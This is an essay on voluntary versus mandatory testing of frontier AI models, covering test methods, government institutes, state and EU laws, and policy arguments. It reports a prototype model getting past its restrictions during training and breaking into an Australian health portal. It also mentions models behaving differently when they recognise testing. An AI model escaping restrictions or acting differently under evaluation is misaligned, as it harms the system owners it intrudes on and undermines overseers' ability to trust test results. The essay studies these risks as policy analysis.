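# Voluntary versus mandatory evaluation of frontier AI models

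## What an evaluation regime is, and which duties are binding today

Evaluating frontier AI models means testing the most capable general-purpose AI systems for abilities and behaviour that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks unaided or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The companies that build these systems run most of the tests. Since 2023 governments have run some too, at first by invitation, and legislators in a few places have begun to write testing into law. The debate is over whether a company should be free to decline the tests, and hardly anyone involved wants them to stop.

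An evaluation regime is the set of rules and customs that determine who tests a model, when and for what, who sees the results, and what happens because of them. A country with no law on evaluation still has a regime, made up of company habits, promises, and whatever informal access its officials can get.

### Frontier models and how people test them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence. Its developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release. Lawmakers mostly use the number of arithmetic operations used in training as a stand-in for danger, because computing power is easier to define in a statute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces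 the text. Illinois adopted the same figure. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk".

A threshold based on computing power lets a company work out before a training run whether its model will exceed it. But computing power may not reflect how dangerous a model is, so California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definition every year from 2027. Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities instead of computing power (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

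An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. One hacking test that features heavily in the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is capture the flag. Testers hide a "flag", typically a short string of text, in a target computer system, and the model has to find it. They give the model a scaffold, which consists of software tools, a prompting procedure and error handling that helps it recover from its mistakes. Scoring needs no judgement because the model either retrieves the flag or fails. Testers can make the task trivial or have it combine many of the steps of a real intrusion. The institute's staff found that a model's performance varied greatly between branches of hacking, so a poor result in one branch does not show that it is weak in the others.

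Biological risk is harder to test because testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. They instead run an uplift study, in which people attempt a harmless task that draws on similar skills. Some can use the model, others have only existing tools such as internet search, and testers measure the difference in performance. How informative the result is depends on how closely the harmless task resembles the harmful one.

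A low score on either kind of test may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. Testers try to draw out more of a model's ability with better prompts, extra training, more tools and deliberate attacks on its safeguards, though the UK institute's staff thought they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to be near the limit of what a model can do. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can also change how it behaves.

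Deeper evaluation also takes more time, which is scarce in pre-deployment testing, before a model reaches customers or the public. The UK institute planned its work in tiers. Automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. If the results were worrying, staff added one to two weeks of manual probing and, for the most serious cases, several weeks of attacks by experts and perhaps an uplift study. Running all the tiers in sequence would probably take longer than the 30 days of early access that Executive Order 14409 provides for.

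### Government institutes and soft law

A government AI institute is a public body that tests frontier models and publishes guidance on testing. The British one began work in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name to the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its early programme covered chemical and biological misuse, hacking, models acting autonomously, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. It also publicly released Inspect, the software it uses to write its tests. AISI does not certify models as safe, because its staff judged the science "too nascent" for that when they set out their early lessons.

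Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI was also founded in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it and shifted its focus towards standards and national security. According to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models never released to the public, with fewer than 200 staff. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced safety guardrails so that evaluators can test what the underlying model can do, which members of the public could not.

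Australia has a younger institute. In July 2026, the minister Andrew Charlton said it was already testing the most powerful models. It works with developers under memorandums of understanding, and Australian researchers take part in joint tests with other countries, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *AI safety science*. Private firms and non-profit groups do similar work. "External evaluator" here means any tester outside the developer, public or private.

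Most of this activity relies on soft law, which means guidance, standards and pledges that set expectations of conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own. A typical example is the safety framework, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Ignoring soft law can still have consequences for a company. CAISI cannot compel anyone to submit a model, but a developer that refused would draw attention and might prompt legislation.

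In a voluntary regime, a developer can decline to take part, or leave, without legal penalty. A regime is mandatory if the law penalizes breaches of at least one of its duties. Because one such duty is enough, "mandatory testing" can mean quite different things.

### Four duties

A mandate can impose four separate duties on a developer. A duty to test requires it to run evaluations, and a duty to disclose requires it to publish the results or report them to an authority. A duty to give access requires it to let external evaluators examine the model, and a duty to pass requires it to meet some standard before release.

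Legislators can impose any of these without the others. A law might require a company to publish whatever tests it chose to run, but leave it free to run few tests, keep outsiders away and release the model whatever the results. That law and one that forbids release without a regulator's approval are both mandatory, but they affect a developer ready to release a model very differently.

The table gives the position in December 2026.

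| Regime | Test | Disclose | Give access | Pass | On whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, CAISI agreements | Free | Free | Free | Free | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, by agreement | None |
| US, Executive Order 14409 | Free | Free | Free | Free | Developers of "covered frontier models" who opt in | None |
| UK | Free | Free | Free | Free | Developers who agree to work with AISI | None |
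| EU AI Act | Binding | Binding, to the Commission's AI Office | Binding, if the Commission asks | No fixed standard, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Binding only as far as the developer's own framework goes | Binding | Free | Free, apart from the developer's own framework | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Up to $1 million per violation |
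| New York, RAISE Act | From 2027, much as in California | From 2027 | Accounts conflict | Free | Large developers of frontier models | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From 2028, as far as the developer's own framework goes | In stages from 2027 | From 2028, to an auditor checking compliance | Free, apart from the developer's own framework | As in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
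| China | Binding, mainly on content | Binding, to the regulator | Binding, on inspection | Binding in practice | Public generative AI services able to sway opinion | Correction orders, suspension, penalties under other laws |
| Australia | Planned | Planned | Planned | None announced | Frontier AI companies operating in the country | "Significant" penalties planned |

California's SB 53, whose design the other two states followed, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, but it doesn't list specific tests the developer must run. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Before or when it releases a model, the company must publish summaries of the assessments it carried out under the framework, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It may lawfully report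 that none did. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

So the law makes a company's own commitments enforceable, whatever they are. A California Legislature analysis of the bill puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, and a company's breach of its own framework counts as a violation. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

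The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly audit, in which an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks and reports. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes this as a requirement for third-party audits of AI models, which slightly overstates it, because nothing in the section obliges the auditor to test the model. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, but may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. None of these duties is binding yet. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a statement of their identity and ownership, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day they fail to do so. The framework and audit requirements take effect a year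 later.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also takes effect at the start of 2027. Illinois modeled its fines on New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Sources disagree about audits. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that New York requires a single independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, whereas Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) finds no counterpart to the Illinois audit in New York law. Both may be right, since the Illinois audit is yearly, but the table leaves the entry open.

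The EU's regime is the only one of the nine that clearly requires developers to evaluate models for a broad range of severe risks. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to carry out evaluations, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to reduce the risks they find. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand the access they need. The Act doesn't require models to pass a test before release. The closest it comes is Article 93, which lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model on a case-by-case basis. Fines can be much larger than those in the American states. A company with $10 billion in worldwide sales could be fined $300 million.

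Only China currently requires companies to pass an evaluation. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company needs the regulator's acceptance before it launches. Assessors look mainly for forbidden content, especially political content, and far less for the ability to work with pathogens or break into computers. The measures also do not single out frontier models. China's duty is the strictest in the table in form, but ranking its regime first would misrepresent the duty's purpose.

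In the UK, AISI tests models by agreement and has no statutory power to demand access to them. Federal arrangements in the US are also voluntary. The five developers that work with CAISI can withdraw at any time, and CAISI has no authority to delay a release. Executive Order 14409 required agencies to design, within 60 days, a framework through which developers may offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not require developers to use the framework. Assessments under the framework may draw on CAISI's existing work, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI innovation and security executive order* (2026).

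Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. But that disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models ten days after the order.

### From pledges to statutes, 2023 to 2026

The voluntary system took shape within about a year. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release. At the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on frontier risks, and several developers agreed to let governments test their models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, while 27 countries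 and the EU recognised that governments had a role in setting the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic began submitting models to the US AI Safety Institute the same year.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. The lasting mandates came from the EU and US states. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them. On 29 September 2025, California's Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that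 December.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) on its own in every major operating system and web browser. It had identified thousands of serious bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic limited access to a consortium of launch partners. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to admit more organisations, while the EU pressed for access to strengthen European defences.

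Much of the earlier debate concerned abilities that models might acquire one day, but Mythos already had one that governments plainly cared about. Only one company had such a model, and CAISI had agreements with only two developers at the time. Google, Microsoft or xAI could have released a model with the same skills without a federal evaluator seeing it first. All three signed agreements with CAISI within weeks, and The Next Web treats Mythos as the catalyst. Executive Order 14409, which followed on 2 June, fits that account because its threshold for a covered model measures only cyber ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* noted that a May draft had allowed for 90 days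 of early access, which the final text cut to 30.

Illinois enacted its law on 6 July. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported that in June a prototype OpenAI model got past its restrictions during training and broke into an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day. After the incident, on 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator and mandatory standards. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*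 also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks.

The reference to development matters because the model that broke into the portal was still in training, so a test at release would have come too late. The Australian duties are still only planned. In *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), written before the November announcement, Baker McKenzie expected legislation for the government's national AI standards to reach Parliament in early 2027.

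## The case for voluntary testing guidance

People who defend voluntary testing mostly want someone outside the company to examine frontier models before release, but they object to making that a legal duty. Several of their reasons predate frontier models. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, made the general argument in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argued that AI develops faster than any traditional regulatory system can follow, which he calls the pacing problem. AI also cuts across industries and agencies, many of its risks fall to no existing agency, and governments hesitate to regulate early while competing with one another. He described soft law as a second-best solution that is often "the only game in town", at least at first.

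This argument depends on how quickly governments can act, so it is weaker wherever a legislature shows that it can write a workable law before the technology changes.

### Speed

An agency can change its guidance once its staff and the companies concerned agree on the new text, whereas a statute must pass a legislature and usually has a grace period before it binds anyone. A 2013 presidential order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, to write a voluntary cybersecurity framework, and NIST issued it in 2014 (Liu, 2026, *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Federation of American Scientists). The EU's AI Act took far longer. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021) analysed it as a formal proposal in November of that year, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Commission could enforce the Act's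 duties for general-purpose models only from August 2026, at least four years and nine months after the proposal.

Congress has moved even more slowly. The AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in 2024, would require a risk review before deployment in areas such as employment, housing and medicine. Its sponsor reintroduced it in December 2025, but it had not reached a floor vote when Liu wrote in September 2026.

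Voluntary guidance is quicker than mandatory rules, but the cybersecurity framework still took a year, far longer than the "weeks" that defenders of guidance often promise. That framework was a first edition, and amending an existing document should take less time. Agreements between an agency and a company do take about weeks. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs with CAISI within weeks of the Mythos announcement, whereas the Illinois audit requirement becomes binding almost 18 months after the state enacted it.

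Voluntary arrangements can also disappear quickly. Liu points out that executive orders and budget-office memos are "easily canceled with a signature". The speed argument therefore holds only if being able to change the rules quickly is worth more than knowing they will last. That is not obvious for a developer planning its testing budget or a government that wants comparable results over several years.

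### Flexibility

Testers change their methods as they learn, which is easier when no statute has fixed those methods. In its first year, the UK's AI Security Institute widened its work on social effects to include criminal misuse and social destabilisation. It chose which models to test partly by their training compute, but admitted that this could miss dangerous ones. Its staff had not settled whether to write narrow hacking tasks or larger, more realistic ones, or how far automated tests could replace weeks of expert work. If a legislature had copied the institute's test list into law that year, it would have made several guesses legally binding, and some would probably have been wrong because the science of testing is still immature.

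Marchant adds that soft law lets several bodies try different approaches at once. He accepts that this can leave companies facing many inconsistent standards.

The argument from flexibility is a good one against laws that prescribe particular tests, but few existing mandates do. The EU requires adversarial testing without listing the tests, and California lets each developer describe its own. A law could also require companies to give evaluators access and let the evaluators choose the tests. The argument is strongest against a duty to pass, because a pass mark requires a specified test. It is much weaker against duties to disclose or to give access, and it would be refuted for those duties if a mandate's tests kept changing as quickly as CAISI's or AISI's.

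### Expertise and cooperation

Developers control the models and the tools built around them, and they employ most of the people who know how to get the best performance out of them. Liu notes that agencies are often too short of resources or too far removed from the industry to supply that knowledge. CAISI, for example, depends on companies for the model versions with reduced guardrails that make its tests informative.

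Defenders of voluntary testing expect a company that chooses to take part to cooperate more fully than one that is forced to, provided that nobody can use the results to punish it. A company that is forced to take part could do only what is required, handing over the public version of its model, answering the questions it was asked and offering nothing else.

Supporters of voluntary testing also expect it to make the relationship between testers and developers more useful. The AI Security Institute describes its role as a "constructive partner" to developers. If its testers find an attack that gets past a model's safeguards, or a subject on which the model complies with plainly harmful requests, they tell the developer, who can fix the flaw before release. If the testers worked for a regulator, the same finding could become evidence in an enforcement case. The company's lawyers would then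 have reasons to dispute it, and perhaps to prefer that the testing had never happened. Marchant makes the milder claim that soft law can "sometimes" make relations cooperative rather than adversarial.

This argument assumes that companies stay quiet mainly because they fear penalties. The Australian incident of 2026 is some evidence against that assumption. OpenAI took months to report its prototype's break-in, even though it faced no fine under any Australian AI statute for reporting it. One case can't settle the matter, and OpenAI may have been worried about other laws, such as those on computer intrusion.

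In principle, a better test of the argument from candour is to compare what several companies give CAISI, without any threat of penalties, with what they give the EU's AI Office, under threat of large ones. The argument fails if the European evaluators receive equally capable versions of the models, equally early and with equally frank answers, but it has much better support than it does now if they receive only the minimum that the Act requires.

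### Ball and Frazier's testing window

In the weeks after Mythos, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a review system that would give the government "first access" to new models. Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, and Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, responded on 5 May with *Kicking the Tires* (2026), the most detailed American proposal for a voluntary scheme. It argued that the president probably could not compel such a review and did not need to.

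Ball and Frazier considered three statutes as a possible basis for a testing requirement. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because using either to impose such a requirement on American companies would stretch the law further than courts would likely accept. They spent longer on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden had used for his testing requirements in 2023. Title I of that Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Title III lets him encourage production of critical goods with loans and grants. Title VII lets him gather information from industry, which comes closest to what a testing requirement would need, but this power is usually used to find weak points in supply chains by taking testimony or inspecting books and records. Ball and Frazier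 concluded that compelled disclosure of a model does not fit neatly under any of these powers.

Their alternative has two stages. A developer whose model has materially new capabilities would give it to CAISI two or three weeks before general release. CAISI would run and publicly disclose objective evaluations to see whether the model matched a clearly established threat. If it did, CAISI would immediately tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps public bodies and businesses defend their networks.

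CISA's director would then have to decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently. If so, the existing Cyber Response and Recovery Fund could pay for vulnerability assessments, malware analysis, threat hunting and network protection for state and local governments and private organisations. The scheme would not stop the release. The aim is to give defenders some of the warning that developers already have, since a developer may know what its model can do weeks or months before a county election office does.

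Ball and Frazier call developers' agreement the biggest "if" in the plan, but they give two reasons to expect it. First, no company wants to be known for skipping the federal tests just before a wave of attacks. They imagine a model with strong hacking skills being released days before the November elections, and the accusations that would follow any disputed result. Second, a short, fixed testing window is better for developers than the alternatives, including a formal review regime. In return, CISA would have to guard what it learned as carefully as it guards vulnerability reports from private researchers, or companies would conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

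Loesel (2026) endorsed the plan two days later in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*. He observed that CAISI's testing already worked without coercion and feared that a mandatory check would become a political choke point.

The legal argument covers only what a president can do alone, and Congress could supply the missing authority whenever it chose. The argument also left out export controls, which the Commerce Department used against two Anthropic models within six weeks. Those controls did not require testing, but a government that can force a model off the market has considerable leverage over a company that declines to be tested. The scheme itself also stretches the law somewhat. Releasing a capable model makes attacks in general more likely, but it isn't clear that a CISA director could call that a "specific" incident about to happen.

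There is also some tension in the account of why developers would agree. They would do so partly to keep a mandatory regime "off the table", yet Ball and Frazier think such a regime would probably be unlawful without new legislation. The threat is therefore only as strong as the prospect of Congress acting, which is modest given its record so far, so developers' main reason to agree would have to be their reputation.

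Two or three weeks is also too short for the several weeks of attacks by experts that the British institute reserves for the most worrying models, which are the models the window is meant for. Executive Order 14409, which followed four weeks later, allowed more time. The scheme would fail by its own standards if a leading developer released a model with Mythos-like skills without offering it to CAISI, or if CAISI raised an alarm and the help reached nobody in time.

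### Britain's fear of losing access

The British government wants testing to stay voluntary. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* on 6 December 2026 that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He warned that Britain might take a legal step and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He thought having rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having many players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. His underlying reason, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), is that frontier development is concentrated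 in the United States and China.

The position is common among countries of Britain's size. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) groups Britain with Canada, Japan, Singapore and others as "middle powers" that face concentrated private power, most of it foreign, and that favour soft law and international harmonisation.

Access to the newest models is at stake, both for British businesses and citizens who want to use them and for AISI, which gets to see them early. Officials fear a new regulator could put AISI's early access at risk, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. That access is valuable to AISI, which recently found, for instance, that two OpenAI tools could defeat its hardest hacking test in five hours.

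Reynolds is right that Britain's access depends on decisions made elsewhere, as events that autumn had shown. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release. It then reversed the request, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported in October, citing the Telegraph. Britain had no testing mandate at the time, so keeping testing voluntary had not protected its access. A mandate might not have either, although it would have given the companies a legal reason to refuse Washington.

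The evidence that a mandate would drive developers away is weaker. The Labour MP Liam Byrne answered that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. A developer that left would lose British customers, and the EU already attaches penalties to its testing duties. The EU did have to press for access to Mythos, but Anthropic was restricting that model everywhere. However, the EU is a much larger market than Britain and can ask for more. Australia will provide a closer test because it is smaller than Britain, equally dependent on foreign models and planning to require independent evaluation. Developers' response to the Australian duties will support the main premise of Reynolds's argument if they withhold models, and make it look doubtful if they comply.

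His own government has not been entirely consistent. In October it tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. This power could coexist with voluntary testing, since it would not require every developer to submit each model before release. But a company nervous enough to leave over mandatory testing might well worry about the inspection power too.

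### What makes soft law work

Marchant had already identified a general advantage of soft law that addresses Reynolds's worry about borders. No legal authority adopts soft law, so no jurisdiction confines it, and the same guidance can apply in London and San Francisco. For the same reason, nobody can enforce it directly, which Marchant calls its Achilles' heel. He concedes that the "good guys" comply and the "bad guys" do not, that companies sometimes use pledges to make a problem look solved, and that the wording is often too vague to measure compliance. Soft law also reassures the public less than regulation does.

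Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez then tried to find out how common the weakness was. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings, describes how they collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI published between 2001 and 2019 and coded each against up to 107 variables and themes. The public sector had created 36% of them, so soft law included more than industry self-regulation. Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation.

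The mechanisms varied widely. *Soft law 2.0*, an account of the same survey, divides them into those a company carries out with its own resources, such as staff training or an internal ethics committee, and those in which outsiders verify what the company does. External verification most resembles testing by AISI or CAISI.

The survey shows that soft law usually lacked provisions for enforcement, but the 30% figure is weak evidence of how well a testing agreement with a government laboratory would hold. The researchers coded what documents contained and did not check whether anyone obeyed them, so a programme with an enforcement mechanism on paper may have achieved nothing, and one without may have worked. The collection also ends in 2019, four years before the first government AI institute. About 79% of it consisted of principles, recommendations and strategies. It included 16 certification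 schemes and other voluntary programmes, which are nearer to a testing agreement.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 101 governance instruments and found soft law to be the "hardest working tier". But only 32 of the recommendations, or 8% of all positive provisions, came from a body with enforcement powers.

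Marchant's remedy is indirect enforcement. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he gives the example of stem cell research, where scientists follow agreed standards because leading journals won't publish their work otherwise. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore a guideline, and courts can treat a well-established guideline as the standard of care in lawsuits. Fear of legislation also helps. *Soft law 2.0* cites the video game publishers who created their own age ratings to avoid government regulation.

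Some of these pressures don't apply to frontier developers, who don't need a journal's permission to sell a model. Reputation, insurance and the prospect of a law still do. Liu adds government contracts, which companies want partly because other customers take them as a recommendation. She supports voluntary frameworks as a way to build technical capacity and cooperation, but thinks Executive Order 14409 is "a poor place to stop".

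Marchant's most important concession in the Carnegie Council essay is that guidelines work less well when following them reduces profits, and he thought AI would present many such cases. They work best when every company gains by following them, for instance because their products then work together. A developer loses little from a test that finds nothing, but a serious flaw found a week before launch may delay its release while a competitor ships. The case for voluntary testing depends on what developers do in that situation. If they regularly cut the tests short or release the model anyway, indirect enforcement has failed when the public most needed it.

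## The case for mandatory evaluation

Supporters of mandates expect developers to release flawed models too often, however well-meaning their staff, because a company bears only part of the harm when a release goes wrong.

### Who pays for a bad release

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a deal, such as the harm a factory's smoke does to neighbours who never bought its goods. A frontier model could harm far more people in the same way. Constantin (2026) reports in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* that on 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI tools had enabled an attack on the country's benefits system. People who claim benefits may have no contract with an AI developer, and they have no say in when it releases a model, though this doesn't show that more testing would have prevented the attack.

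Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $20 million in delay and staff time, and would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by half a percentage point. The test would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, the test would save it only $5 million in expected losses, less than the test costs. More generally, if a test costs *c* and lowers the probability of a harm *H* by Δ*p*, society gains when Δ*p* × *H* > *c*, but a developer that bears a share *s* of the harm gains only when *s* × Δ*p* × *H* > *c*. The smaller *s* is, the more worthwhile tests the developer will skip.

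Much of the disagreement with defenders of voluntary testing is about the size of *s*. Ball and Frazier's confidence in reputation implies that it is large. Lawsuits increase it too, so a government could leave testing to developers and try to make them pay for any damage. But victims would have to trace the harm to a particular model, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Once the damage exceeds what the company is worth, *s* falls as the damage grows, so liability is weakest against the catastrophes that most worry supporters of mandates.

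The calculation also omits the benefits of new models to outsiders. A better model may help defenders find flaws in their software, for instance, so society loses more from a month's delay than the developer does. If these benefits are large enough, a developer may test about as much as it should, or even too much. The case for mandates therefore depends on the harm to outsiders outweighing the benefits they lose through delay. That is plausible for a model that can attack power grids but much less so for a slightly better office assistant, which is a reason to limit mandates to a few severe risks.

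### Skipping, leaving and never signing

A developer that gains too little from a voluntary test can skip it without being fined. Skipping it might bring bad publicity, but that is a poor substitute for a penalty because nobody outside the company would know what the test would have found.

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can take part for years and then leave. It has the most reason to leave when it expects a bad result, so the agreement is least dependable for the models that evaluators most want to examine. Critics add that developers have already weakened some of their own safety promises. Even generous access depends on the company remaining willing to give it. Lin (2026) reports in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, roughly the same access as the employees who assess risk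 for the company. METR doesn't need Anthropic's permission to publish what it finds, although Anthropic can make it withhold some categories of information, such as customer data. Few statutes would secure that much access, but Anthropic's competitors don't have to match it.

Voluntary evaluation misses companies that never sign an agreement. CAISI's agreements cover five American developers but not Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, which said in August that Qwen had recorded more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Those are open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. A statute would apply to every company within its reach, including one founded next year. Congress could require Alibaba to test the models it sells in the United States, but it could not easily stop Americans from downloading files that the company posts abroad. This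 argument for a mandate is therefore strong for American companies that refuse to sign but weak for foreign companies that give their models away.

These arguments depend on the one about harm to outsiders. If developers bore the full consequences of a bad release, they would have little reason to skip tests or abandon agreements, and a mandate would mostly add paperwork. If they don't, requiring tests is not enough, because a company that gains too little from testing also gains too little from acting on the results. It might run every test the law required, find something alarming and release the model anyway. Anyone persuaded by the argument therefore has reason to consider also requiring models to pass the tests.

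### Why Amodei changed his mind

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic had asked for much less over the previous few years.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already expected that AI might one day act dangerously on its own or help someone make a biological weapon, but did not know what form those risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written that early could have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Amodei had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he says, those that barely matter are likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. A statute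 is also much harder to rewrite than a company's own policy. For this reason, he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic risks.

Transparency seemed the better choice because developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, and lawmakers could later use that evidence to write narrower rules. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws for this reason. When it endorsed SB 53, it also asked for more detail about developers' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules.

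Mythos changed Amodei's view. He says the model "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI systems now matter strategically to whole countries. He expects that biological risks may soon follow, with serious risks from autonomous AI perhaps not long after. He also worries about how long laws take to pass. Congress can take several years to act, and he thinks governments' current early steps are at least a year behind the technology. Marchant used the same gap in speed to argue for soft law, but Amodei sees it as a reason to start legislating now.

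The evidence from Mythos is strong for hacking but has little bearing on the other dangers. By the standard Amodei applied in 2024, lawmakers might still wait to see what biological risk from AI looks like before they regulate it. A footnote in his essay suggests a reply, though he does not use it for this purpose. Attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, and the worst outcomes could be much more severe. Waiting for a demonstration could therefore do far more harm than it did with software, where defenders can at least patch the flaws. I think this is a good reason to require tests for biological risk early, but legislators would still have to decide which result should stop a release.

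### What Anthropic wants Congress to require

Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if they are badly designed or made. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block a release only over those four risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

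The legislative proposal that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay fills in the details. It covers developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's figure, but only if the company also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to:

- test for all four risks and publish a summary of the results;
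- publish a risk report at least every six months, which would also cover substantially riskier models that they use only internally;
- report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days;
- regularly engage at least one independent evaluator, starting within six months of the law's enactment.

The evaluator would have access to the company's most capable models and unredacted reports, and would publish its own view of the risks. Anthropic admits that a mature supply of such evaluators does not yet exist. It also worries that companies would shop around for the most lenient one, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases.

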